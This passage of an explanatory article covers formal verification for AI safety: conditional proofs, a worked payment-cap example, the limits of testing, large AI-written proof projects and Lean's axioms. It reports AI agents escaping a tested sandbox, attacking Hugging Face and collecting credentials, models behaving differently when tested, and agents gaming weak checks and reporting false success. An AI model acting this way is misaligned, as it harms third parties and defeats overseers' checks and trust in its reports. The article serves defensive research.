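# Formal verification for AI safety: what proofs can assure and what they must assume

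## What a formal proof about an AI system says

Formal verification means writing a proof, which a computer can check, that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) names Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that have adopted it. One of its best-known successes is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart). Its developers proved that its code matches a formal description of what the kernel should do.

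Results like this one led researchers to hope they could do the same for AI. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to seL4 and to HACMS, a US defence research programme on high-assurance software. They suggested that engineers could run AI on verified foundations and also verify the designs of AI systems themselves. The obstacle was the human labour involved, which Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, described as gargantuan in the case of seL4. They expected AI to take over most such work. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-f automatically proved 56.5% of the theorems in MetaMath, a library of computer-checked mathematics, and in 2022 a group at Meta reached 82.6%. Tegmark and Omohundro also stressed that a finished proof is easy to check whoever or whatever wrote it, so people could use a proof from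 an AI system they do not trust.

### The conditional form of a guarantee

Results in this field share one form:

A, M ⊨ S

A formal proof about an AI system shows that, under assumptions A, the system description M satisfies the specification S. Russell and colleagues state this as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ."

M is a mathematical model of the system, for instance the text of a program together with an exact account of what each instruction does. The proof is about M, and it applies to the real system only as far as M describes that system correctly. S is the requirement, written in a formal language and exact enough that every possible behaviour of M either meets it or breaks it. Many specifications require the output to meet one condition whenever the input meets another. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri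 et al.) calls the input condition a precondition and the output condition a postcondition. A is whatever the proof takes as given.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) starts from three inputs that a person must supply before verification can begin: a description of the system (S, called M above), a description of its environment (E) and the property to verify (Φ). In the paper's running example, the system is a self-driving car with its software, the environment is the traffic and people around it, and the property is that the car keeps a minimum distance from every other object while it moves. A verification tool takes the three inputs and outputs "yes" or "no". With a "no", it usually returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. Dolcetti and colleagues add "unknown" for cases where the tool runs out of time.

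The description of the environment is part of A. Wing says the reason to write it down is to make explicit the assumptions about the surroundings in which the system will run. Verifiers often deliberately make this description broad enough to include behaviour that never happens in practice, since a property that holds for all of that behaviour also holds for the part that does happen. A usually contains other assumptions too. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, that the hardware works as the formal description predicts, that about 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly code are correct, and that the kernel has started up properly, which leaves about 1,200 lines of start-up code outside the proof. The developers regard the list as an achievement because anyone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few small, specific items instead of many thousands of lines of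 code. Some researchers call such a written list, attached to one theorem, a trust bundle.

The proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule of logic from the assumptions, the definition of M or earlier steps. A proof checker is a small program that accepts the chain only if every step obeys the rules. Finding the proof is the hard part, and people do it with the help of larger programs such as Isabelle/HOL, which the seL4 developers used, or Lean. In Dafny, a programming language built for verification, the programmer writes the requirement beside the code and the tool does part of the proving automatically.

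### A program that caps a daily payment

Suppose a firm lets an AI model pay its bills, and puts a short program between the model and the bank to limit spending to $1,000 a day. The program stores one number, t, the total paid so far today, which starts at 0. It reacts to two kinds of event:

- When a request to pay an amount a arrives, the program tests whether a > 0 and t + a ≤ 1,000. If both hold, it sends the payment and adds a to t. Otherwise it rejects the request and leaves t alone.
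- When the clock signals a new day, the program sets t back to 0.

Given requests for 600, 300 and 200 on one day, the program pays the 600 and the 300, which brings t to 900, and rejects the 200.

The specification is that, for any sequence of events of any length, the payments the program sends between one new-day signal and the next total at most 1,000.

The proof is by induction. To prove a statement for every number of events, one proves it for zero events and then proves that, if it holds after n events, it still holds after n + 1. The statement that works here is slightly stronger than the specification:

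t equals the sum of the payments sent today, and t ≤ 1,000.

Before any event, the program has sent nothing and t is 0, so the statement holds. Suppose it holds after n events. If the next event is a request that the program rejects, nothing changes. If the program accepts the request, t and the sum of today's payments both grow by a, so they remain equal, and the program has already checked that the new total is at most 1,000. If the next event is a new-day signal, t becomes 0, and so does the sum for the new day. The description includes no other kinds of event, so the statement holds after n + 1 events and therefore after any number of them, which implies the specification.

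A failed proof is also informative. If the test a > 0 were removed and the bank ignored negative amounts, a request for −500 would lower t by 500 although no money moved, so t would no longer equal the sum of the payments. The proof would fail at the step for accepted requests, and this failure makes a counterexample easy to find. Requests for 1,000, −500 and 500, in that order, would send $1,500 out of the account.

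The AI model does not appear in the proof. The proof's environment is "any sequence of events whatever", so the cap holds whether the model's requests are sensible, mistaken or designed to get round the limit. This is the method's main attraction, but in exchange the proof leaves several things out.

The description leaves out the actual time. It defines a day as whatever lies between two new-day signals, so if somebody resets the computer's clock twice in an afternoon, the program can pay out $3,000 before evening and the theorem remains true. The description also gives t and a no currency, so a request for 900 passes the test whether the bank reads it as 900 yen or 900 pounds. The theorem covers only payments that this program sends. If the model can also reach a saved credit card, it can spend the firm's money without triggering any event in the description. The description also lets t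 grow without limit, but many programs store whole numbers as signed 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. In such a program, a huge request can make t + a wrap round to a negative number, which is below any cap.

Russell and colleagues divide these problems into two kinds. Either an assumption is false, as when somebody resets the clock, or the system meets its formal requirement but behaves in a way that people do not want. The payment cap can fail in the second way even if every assumption holds, because it permits $1,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $1,000 two minutes later. If the firm objects to that, the fault is in the specification. Engineers distinguish "Did I build the system right?" from "Did I build the right system?", and a proof can answer only the first question.

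*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes software much like this, a small Rust library that caps what an AI agent (a model that acts through software over many steps) spends on calls to commercial models. The paper also collects 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets. Before each call, the library reserves a cautious estimate of the cost, and it blocks any call that the remaining budget cannot cover. Khan lists in a table which properties are guaranteed and what each one assumes. The compiler ensures that no part of the program can copy a budget or spend it twice. The cap check is one line of arithmetic, as in the example above. Only tests support the cost estimates, which do not cover reasoning models because providers bill for hidden reasoning text that the limit on output length does not bound. The library caps the spending that the provider reports, which equals the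 actual bill only if the provider reports truthfully.

The payment proof also assumes that events arrive one at a time. If two copies of the program both read t = 900 before either has updated it, each will allow a payment of 100 and the day's total will be 1,100. Khan reproduced this kind of race among several agents that shared one budget. A Python program without safeguards overspent in all 30 runs, while one that locked the counter properly never overspent. The faulty program does not compile in the Rust version.

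### Four things a proof can be about

"Verified AI" can refer to very different objects. The bill-paying system contains four, and a proof about one does not automatically apply to the others.

A proof can be about a model's trained weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine the model's output for every input. M is then the network itself, treated as a mathematical function. A specification might require that the amount the network proposes never exceeds the invoice total for any invoice in an exactly described set. Wing writes this kind of problem as D, M ⊨ P, where P is the property and D states assumptions about the data on which the network will run, since nobody builds a network to work on arbitrary data. Researchers have proved safety properties of a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. The networks in such work are small. Dolcetti and colleagues report that the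 benchmark networks in the field's annual competition have between a few hundred and a few million weights, compared with hundreds of billions in large language models.

The payment cap is an example of the software around the model, the containment layer through which the model's chosen actions take effect. This layer is ordinary code that people can read, and the established methods apply to it. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building AI agents, by treating the model as a source of arbitrary actions, just as the payment proof treats requests. They also assume what they call effect exclusivity, which means that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified layer. In the payment example, this assumption rules out a second payment channel.

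Verification can also apply to what a model produces, such as programs, designs and proofs. The firm could ask the model to write the payment program and supply the proof with it. If the checker accepts the proof, the firm need not trust the model's competence or honesty on that point, but somebody still has to read the specification and decide whether it is the right one. The idea predates modern AI. George Necula's 1998 thesis proposed proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof of its own compliance, and Tegmark and Omohundro built their programme on it. The PocketFlow proof is an example, since language models generated the specification, the system description and the proof, and Dafny checked the result. Because the specification also came from language models, Moon and Varshney added automatic tests to reject specifications that were vacuous, meaning trivially true.

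Finally, a proof can concern a system's effects on the world. "The firm never loses more than $1,000 a day" is a claim about bank balances, so it also covers losses through fraud, saved cards and employees with cheque books. Tegmark and Omohundro aim to prove such claims with what they call provable contracts, secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it allows a physical action. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not run without a proof that its product is safe. Such a proof needs a world model, a formal description of the environment in which the system acts, and whether its conclusion is true depends on how well the model fits that environment.

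### What safety engineers mean by assurance

Safety engineers had terms for incomplete guarantees long before anyone applied them to AI. The international standard on assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea for the US Department of Defense. There, the claim is that an AI system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope", a condition that plays the same role as A.

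Engineers set out their grounds in a document called an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the safety case formally in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry is again conditional, since the document must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides a case into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that connects them. Some steps of the argument can be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Most are what Rushby calls inductive: they give strong reasons and leave some doubt. (This sense of the word has nothing to do with proof by induction, which is deductive.)

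A formal proof fits into an assurance case as a deductive step. For the payment cap, the case would contain the theorem along with a test of the clock, the bank's documentation on currencies, and an audit showing that the model holds no other payment credentials. ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish a valid argument, whose conclusion is true if its premises are, from a sound one, which is valid and has true premises. A proof checker establishes validity, but soundness also depends on the clock, the bank and the audit.

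Rushby also distinguishes correctness from safety. An assurance case for software usually claims that the code meets its requirements, while a case for a whole system claims that the system is safe. Rushby reported in 2015 that investigators in civil aviation had traced no serious aircraft incidents to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements that the software carried out.

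## Why a proof can show more than testing

Most of what people know about the reliability of software, and nearly everything they know about the reliability of AI models, comes from testing. Testing involves running the system on a sample of inputs and checking the results. This works well for everyday purposes and requires no formal description, but it supports only limited conclusions about inputs outside the sample.

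### What a run of passed tests is worth

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs that it meets in use, and a tester picks n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that the system passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a system has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, so a tester who sees 300 passes has good reason to think that p is below 1%. To get the general rule, one looks for the value of p at which n passes in a row would have a chance of exactly 5%:

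(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million therefore takes about three million passed tests with no failures. If one test fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. For an AI agent whose tasks take an hour each, three million tests add up to about 340 years of running time, although many copies can run in parallel. Even one failure in a million may be too many. At that rate, a company whose model handles a billion requests a day would see a thousand failures daily, and it would need three billion passed tests to support a claim of at most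 one failure a day.

The rule also depends on the tests resembling real use. The faulty version of the payment program from the previous section accepts negative amounts, but it would pass a test on three million invoices from the firm's archive, because none of them has a negative amount. The tester could then correctly claim a failure rate below one in a million for invoices of that kind, but the program would still accept a request for −500 if somebody sent one.

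Some failures are so rare that random tests will practically never trigger them. For example, a program might misbehave only if its input starts with one particular sequence of eight bytes. There are 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) such sequences. A computer trying a million random inputs per second would take about 580,000 years, on average, to hit the right one.

Testers can often do better than this with fuzzers, which run software on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and wait for a crash. Many fuzzers track which parts of the code each input reaches and keep the inputs that reach new parts. If the program compares the eight bytes one at a time, each correct byte takes it one step further, so the fuzzer can work out the sequence byte by byte in a few thousand guesses. But anyone who wanted to hide a trigger would have the program first scramble the bytes with a cryptographic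 hash, so that a guess with seven correct bytes has the same visible effect as a guess with none.

### Claims about every input

"No input makes this program crash" is a claim about all inputs. One input that crashes the program refutes it, and anyone can confirm this by running the program on that input. Testing cannot show that the claim is true unless every input has been tried.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, put this in the language of logic. Let R(a, w) be a check that a computer can always finish, such as "input w makes program a do something forbidden within a given number of steps". The statement that a is unsafe then has the form

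∃w R(a, w)

which means that some w passes the check. Logicians call this a Σ1 statement. If it is true, one example of w (a witness) is enough to settle it. The statement that a is safe has the form

∀w ¬R(a, w)

which means that every w fails the check. This is a Π1 statement, and no single w can serve as a witness for it. What does settle it is a proof.

Kang and Kim consider a loop in which an AI model proposes candidate attacks, a computer tries each one, and the search stops when it runs out of budget. Any attack the loop reports is real, so its only errors are missed attacks. Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Kang and Kim use this theorem to show that the loop must miss attacks on infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model is.

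The statement that a proof exists, on the other hand, is Σ1, because one valid proof settles it. So once somebody finds a proof of safety, a computer can check that finite text instead of endlessly many inputs, which nobody can check one by one.

Testing can show as much as a proof when there are few enough possible inputs. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. A computer can try them all, and the complete list of results amounts to a proof. Testing every input quickly becomes impractical as inputs get larger. The number of possible files of up to 64 megabytes, the limit in a study discussed below, has more than 150 million digits.

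A proof can cover more possibilities than anyone could test because it groups them into a few cases that one argument can handle. The payment proof grouped them into accepted requests, rejected requests and new days.

Tests remain the natural way to settle claims that a single example can prove, and some proofs need such a test as well. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small operating system from MIT that students use in their lab work. One of their theorems states that when a user types "echo hello world", the only output that can appear on the screen is "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. An operating system that never displayed anything would also satisfy this theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that this is easy to rule out by starting the system, typing the command and seeing the words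 appear.

### Attackers look for what the tests missed

The rule of three applies to inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses the input. If only one input in a trillion breaks a system, ordinary users may never encounter it, but an attacker who can work out which one it is will succeed on the first attempt. Security therefore depends less on the failure rate than on whether a bad input exists and how hard it is to find.

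Past tests are a poor guide to how hard the remaining bugs are to find, because different search methods find different bugs. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared Fuzzilli, a fuzzer, with BigSleep, a system built on a large language model. Google regularly runs both on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. Over six months, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap. This comparison tends to understate the overlap, so Google's team also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that it was closer to 60%. Even at 60%, each tool could find many bugs that the other could not. Groß recommends using both. But a developer who had relied on years of fuzzing would have been unprepared for an attacker with a language model, and nobody knows what the next search method will find.

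AI agents have already defeated a tested barrier. Kang and Kim describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI ran agents based on an unreleased model through hacking exercises in an isolated environment, with production safeguards switched off. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolation, but the agents escaped through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access, by combining several previously unknown vulnerabilities. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and collected login credentials.

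A model that can recognise tests can behave well during them and differently the rest of the time. The tests are then no longer a sample of real use, so the 3/n bound on the failure rate does not apply, however large n is.

The payment proof does not have this weakness because it covers every possible sequence of requests. An attacker can still target its assumptions, such as the one about the clock. Kang and Kim likewise say that safety proofs in general move the remaining risk elsewhere. Moving the risk still helps a defender, who can concentrate on protecting a short list of assumptions.

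### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

When a programmer reports that code has passed its tests, you have to trust that the programmer chose thorough tests and reported the results honestly. A formal proof requires much less trust, because anyone can rerun the checker, and it rejects an invalid step whether the error is accidental or deliberate.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) called writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. These models sometimes produce confident nonsense, which is dangerous in a legal brief or a medical summary. In a proof it only wastes time, because the checker rejects the attempt and the model tries again. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handcrafted code without one.

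The argument matters for AI safety because developers increasingly depend on work by models whose motives they cannot establish. Reviewing this work by eye is slow, and a capable model might hide a flaw where reviewers are unlikely to notice it. If the model also has to supply a proof, reviewers can leave the proof to the checker, provided the checker has no bugs, and read only the theorem and the program it is about.

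An untrusted author can do damage at those points. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to make a program crash-free and prove it. The agent could replace the program with one that ignores its input and exits at once. The new program never crashes, so a short proof of that would be valid, but it would be useless to the developer because the program no longer does its job.

Real projects have run into milder versions of this. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), researchers had AI agents write low-level security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, and recorded the defects that survived. One was an encoder for post-quantum cryptography that was correct for only one set of parameters. Another was a transposed step in the derivation of a key, which passed every check that the proof tool required. The researchers also saw an agent get around a weak check and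 report success.

So the argument works only if somebody other than the untrusted author controls the theorem. Two large projects did this in autumn 2026. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem derived their theorems mechanically from existing tests, while Google DeepMind had people guide and approve the specifications.

### Crash-free proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) observes that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in ordinary software. Anthropic and Theorem wanted to show that AI could also prove that code has no such bugs, even if it wasn't written with proofs in mind.

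Anthropic and Theorem took their theorems from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software. Each project in OSS-Fuzz has one or more fuzz harnesses, short programs that test a library using a string of bytes as input. A harness for a compression library, for example, might compress the bytes, decompress the result and stop with an error if it differs from the original. The fuzzer runs the harness on as many inputs as time allows, whereas Anthropic and Theorem set out to prove that the harness would succeed on every possible input.

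Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the process works:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors with an openly published instruction set. For code in C and C++, it adds checks that stop the program as soon as it touches memory that it should not touch or performs an operation that the language leaves undefined. These faults often do their damage silently. With the checks in place they become crashes, so a proof that the program never crashes also rules them out.
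2. Software joins the compiled program to formal descriptions of the RISC-V processor and of how Linux runs a process, and generates the theorem. Nobody writes any part of it by hand.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, a proof system comparable to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent comes across a real bug, it repairs the library. The software then generates a new theorem for the repaired program, and the agent proves that one.

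In the last step, the agent can cheat by "repairing" a program until nothing in it can fail. To discourage this, the developers penalised patches and gave the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected. They also logged and audited every patch.

The theorem states that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory fault and no failed assertion (an assertion is a condition written into the code that the programmer expects always to hold). This covers every response the described operating system can give and every layout of the program in memory. For the compression harness, it also means decompression always recovers the original data, since the harness would otherwise stop with an error.

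Claude produced such proofs for 239 harnesses in 123 libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The Russian technology site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that a typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, for a program of about 18,000 processor instructions. Claude could not prove other targets, and Anthropic is publishing specifications for some of them so that others can try.

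The attempt to prove these libraries correct supports the coverage argument. It exposed hundreds of bugs in code that fuzzers had already tested and that had a long record of passed tests. One was a security flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try.

The theorem depends on accurate descriptions of the processor and operating system. These descriptions cover only a program that runs as a single thread, within a fixed amount of memory and with all its code in one file. OpenNET notes that this leaves out bugs that arise when several threads run at once, when a program loads libraries as it runs, or when the hardware misbehaves. Most people use these libraries on Intel, AMD or ARM chips, where a different compilation produces different machine code. For them, the proof is strong evidence about the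 source code but not a theorem about the program on their own computer.

Lim and colleagues object to the choice of theorem because a harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls to a library, while other programs may use the library differently. They illustrate the problem with a small library that can open a stream of data, read bytes from it and close it. The read function should never copy more bytes than remain in the stream, but it mistakenly compares the number of bytes requested with the length of the whole stream.

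The harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. On a first read, the whole stream remains to be read, so the mistaken comparison gives the right answer and the proof succeeds for every input up to 64 MB. Reading a stream in several pieces is also normal use. If a program opens a 64-byte stream and asks for 40 bytes twice, only 24 bytes remain at the second read. The function compares 40 with the full 64, so it copies all 40 bytes, including 16 from whatever lies next in memory.

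This example shows how easily the label "verified library" could mislead. It does not show that testing is better, since a fuzzer with the same harness would also miss the bug. Lim and colleagues want to replace the usual harnesses with ones that can turn the input bytes into any legal sequence of calls. Such a harness must include the rules for using the library, because a program that reads from a stream it has already closed may crash even if the library is correct. They have built these harnesses for 29 libraries and published them as a challenge. They expect the proofs to be harder, since the prover must reason about sequences of any length and about whatever the library stores between calls.

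Anthropic and Theorem also tried richer specifications. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal account of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. CPython has no official formal definition, so no proof could show that this account was right. The researchers instead ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

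### Signal's encryption, down to the machine code

Google DeepMind's project examined a single piece of software in more depth: libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol used by the messaging app Signal and other services. Cryptographers had studied the protocol's design for years, but a mistake in the code can defeat the protections of a good design. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that the code delivers the protections the design promises. They describe their results as the first proofs to connect guarantees of this kind to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

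A person guided one AI agent as it wrote specifications in Lean. A formal description of AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of ARM processors, defined what each machine instruction does. Other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only after Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.

The theorems cover PQXDH, the handshake in which two users agree on their first secret keys, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys as the users exchange messages. The proofs establish forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read yesterday's messages. They also establish post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes secret again after a theft, once the two sides have exchanged fresh keys. The other properties proved are the secrecy of the handshake and authentication,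 which means that an attacker cannot impersonate either user.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. (The figure is "over three million" in the summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026).) The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that a reader has to trust. At 50 lines a page, the proofs would fill 130,000 pages and the trusted part about 520. A team of specialists could read 520 dense pages, though not easily, since the trusted part is three times as long as the whole source code of seL4.

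EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes what the theorems do not cover. As in Anthropic's study, the proof is about a small test program linked with the library. The program sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages, so the theorems do not cover group chats. The researchers also excluded key generation. The rest of the phone is not covered either, so spyware that reads messages off the screen would not contradict any of the theorems.

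The proofs also assume that the underlying cryptography is sound, in one of two ways. Computational proofs model an attacker as a program with limited time and show that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of its building blocks, such as a cipher. The computational proofs for Signal cover only attackers with ordinary computers. Symbolic proofs are more abstract and assume the building blocks are perfect, so nobody can read an encrypted message without the key. DeepMind's result about future attackers with quantum computers is symbolic and concerns the secrecy of the handshake.

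To see whether their theorems could detect real mistakes, the researchers put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program. For each bug, they obtained a machine-checked proof that the altered program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is good evidence that those theorems are not vacuous, because a vacuous theorem would have held for the faulty versions too. It is weaker evidence that the theorems would detect other kinds of mistakes, since two bugs are a small sample.

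### What a proof now costs

Verifying the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Lim and colleagues estimate that building the kernel took about two person-years, so the proof took about ten times as much work. Few companies would pay for that except on the most critical software. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would change this, and the projects of 2026 support the prediction.

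| Project | What the proofs cover | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | about 20 person-years |
| xv6, with AI agents | 6,657 lines of C and assembly code | about 1.6 million | 102 days |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 harnesses in 123 libraries | about 180 million | a few weeks |
| AlphaProof Code | a test program linked with libsignal | about 6.5 million | four weeks |

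The fairest comparison with seL4 is xv6, since both are operating-system kernels of similar size. If Kaashoek and Zeldovich had both worked full time on xv6 for the 102 days, they would have spent a little over half a person-year. Their task was harder in some respects, because their kernel runs on several processor cores at once and its developers had not designed it for verification. The proof also starts from the machine code, so it does not rely on the compiler being correct. But they could use methods and tools that did not exist when the seL4 project began. Their theorems do not show that every program keeps making progress, or that one program's secrets cannot leak to another.

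Human expertise remained important. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They did not have to read the 1.6 million lines of proof, because Rocq checked them. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official formal description of the RISC-V processor. A proof that relied on the uncorrected description would have assumed something false about the hardware.

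AI-written proofs are often very long. The seL4 proof has about 23 lines for each line of code, while the xv6 proof has about 240. Much of the difference probably comes from working with machine code, where the proof has to follow every register and memory address. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, worked from Rust source code, and Rust already rules out many memory errors. Their agents helped to verify 16,700 lines of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, with 237,000 lines of Lean, or about 14 for each line of Rust. Length matters less now that people seldom read the proofs, but the computing still costs money. Lim and colleagues list the price of generating proofs among the things that must improve before verification becomes as routine as fuzzing.

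Writing proofs faster also makes it more practical to keep software verified as it changes. A proof about compiled code applies to one exact version, so every update needs a new proof. When a proof takes years, developers have to freeze the program or let the guarantee lapse. If an agent can redo the proof in days, they can keep updating the program and keep it verified.

Human effort has shifted to deciding what to prove. Ho and colleagues report that agents helped them turn cryptographic standards into formal specifications, but that this work still needs expert design and review. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), from the verification company Runtime Verification, describes a case where a model did all of this work. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, asked a Claude model to formalise part of the company's software in Lean. A couple of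 short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but do not accept that it shows the code is correct. The model had written both the formal description of the software and the properties to prove about it, so the checker could confirm only that the two agreed.

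## Axioms, proof checkers and trust bundles

A checked proof shows that a statement follows from certain assumptions. In Lean, the proof system behind the Signal and SymCrypt results, one command lists most of those assumptions, but a reader has to look elsewhere for the rest.

### How Lean accepts a theorem

Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. An object of the type "whole number" is a number such as 7. An object of the type "P and Q" is a pair that contains a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The following theorem states that if P and Q hold, then Q and P hold:

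```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, and everything after it is the proof, which splits the pair `h` and puts its two halves back in the opposite order.

Lean handles a theorem in three steps:

1. It translates the statement into an exact internal form, expanding any notation and filling in details that the author left implicit.
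2. It builds a proof term, which is the whole proof written out as a single object. Authors seldom write this object themselves, as in the example. They usually write tactics, which are instructions such as "simplify" or "use induction", and Lean runs a small program for each one to build the term. AI models that write Lean proofs mostly write tactics too.
3. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. If the two match, Lean accepts the theorem, and later proofs can use it.

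A buggy tactic may build a faulty term, but the kernel should reject it, so most of Lean's code can contain errors without causing Lean to accept a false theorem.

Lean's usual editor shows two blue check marks beside an accepted theorem. According to Lean's reference manual, they mean that the kernel accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and in every file it imports. A reader who relies on the check marks therefore also relies on whoever wrote the imported files.

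### What the axiom list shows

An axiom in Lean is an object that an author declares to exist without constructing it. If its type is a statement, Lean counts the axiom as a proof of that statement. Lean's *Axioms* names three that are an important part of how people do mathematics in Lean:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, so that one can replace the other anywhere.
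- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one. The fractions 1/2 and 2/4 are different pairs of numbers, and this axiom makes them the same number once somebody has defined when two pairs are equivalent.
- `Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one member and supplies a member, with no method for finding it. Lean's textbook remarks that it "magically produces" data. With the other two axioms, it implies that every statement is either true or false.

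Lean also uses axioms to keep track of shortcuts. An author who has not yet proved something can write `sorry` in place of the proof, and Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. The editor flags a theorem that contains `sorry`, but a finished theorem that relies on an earlier lemma containing `sorry` still gets its blue check marks.

The kernel performs long calculations slowly, so another shortcut is to have Lean compile the calculation into machine code, run it and accept the answer. Recent versions of Lean record each such answer as a separate axiom with `_native` in its name. Anyone who relies on a theorem proved this way has to trust the kernel, the compiler and any fast substitutes that programmers have written for library functions. Independent checkers cannot confirm these answers because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

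The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems.

| Entry in the list | What it means |
|---|---|
| `propext`, `Quot.sound`, `Classical.choice` | The proof uses Lean's standard logic |
| `sorryAx` | Part of the proof is missing |
| A name containing `_native` | The proof relies on the result of a compiled calculation |
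| Any other name | Somebody added an axiom, and the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom |

A developer can also make the build fail if the list changes, so that a library update can't add a new axiom unnoticed.

Added axioms need this scrutiny because Lean accepts false ones. Its logic includes a statement called `False`, which has no proof and implies every other statement. An author who declares `False` as an axiom can prove that 2 = 5 in one more line. Lean cannot check in general whether new axioms are consistent.

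A bad axiom can look reasonable. A function that works on lists of any type, such as one that reverses a list, seems unable to make use of what the items are. Doubling every number and then reversing the list should therefore give the same result as reversing it and then doubling. One might declare as an axiom that all such functions behave this way. In some programming languages they do, but Lean's standard axioms imply that there is a function that empties any list of natural numbers and leaves all other lists alone. Suppose a list has one item that is not a number, and we convert that item to 42. Converting the item and then applying the function gives an empty list, but applying the function first and then converting gives a list containing 42. The new axiom implies that these two lists are equal, so it contradicts Lean's standard axioms, and adding it to them makes every statement provable.

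### Assumptions about a deployed system

The payment program in the first section sends at most $1,000 between one new-day signal and the next. The firm wants to know something slightly different, namely that at most $1,000 leaves its account on each calendar day. This follows from the program's cap only with further assumptions, which an author can collect in one structure and pass to the theorem:

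```lean
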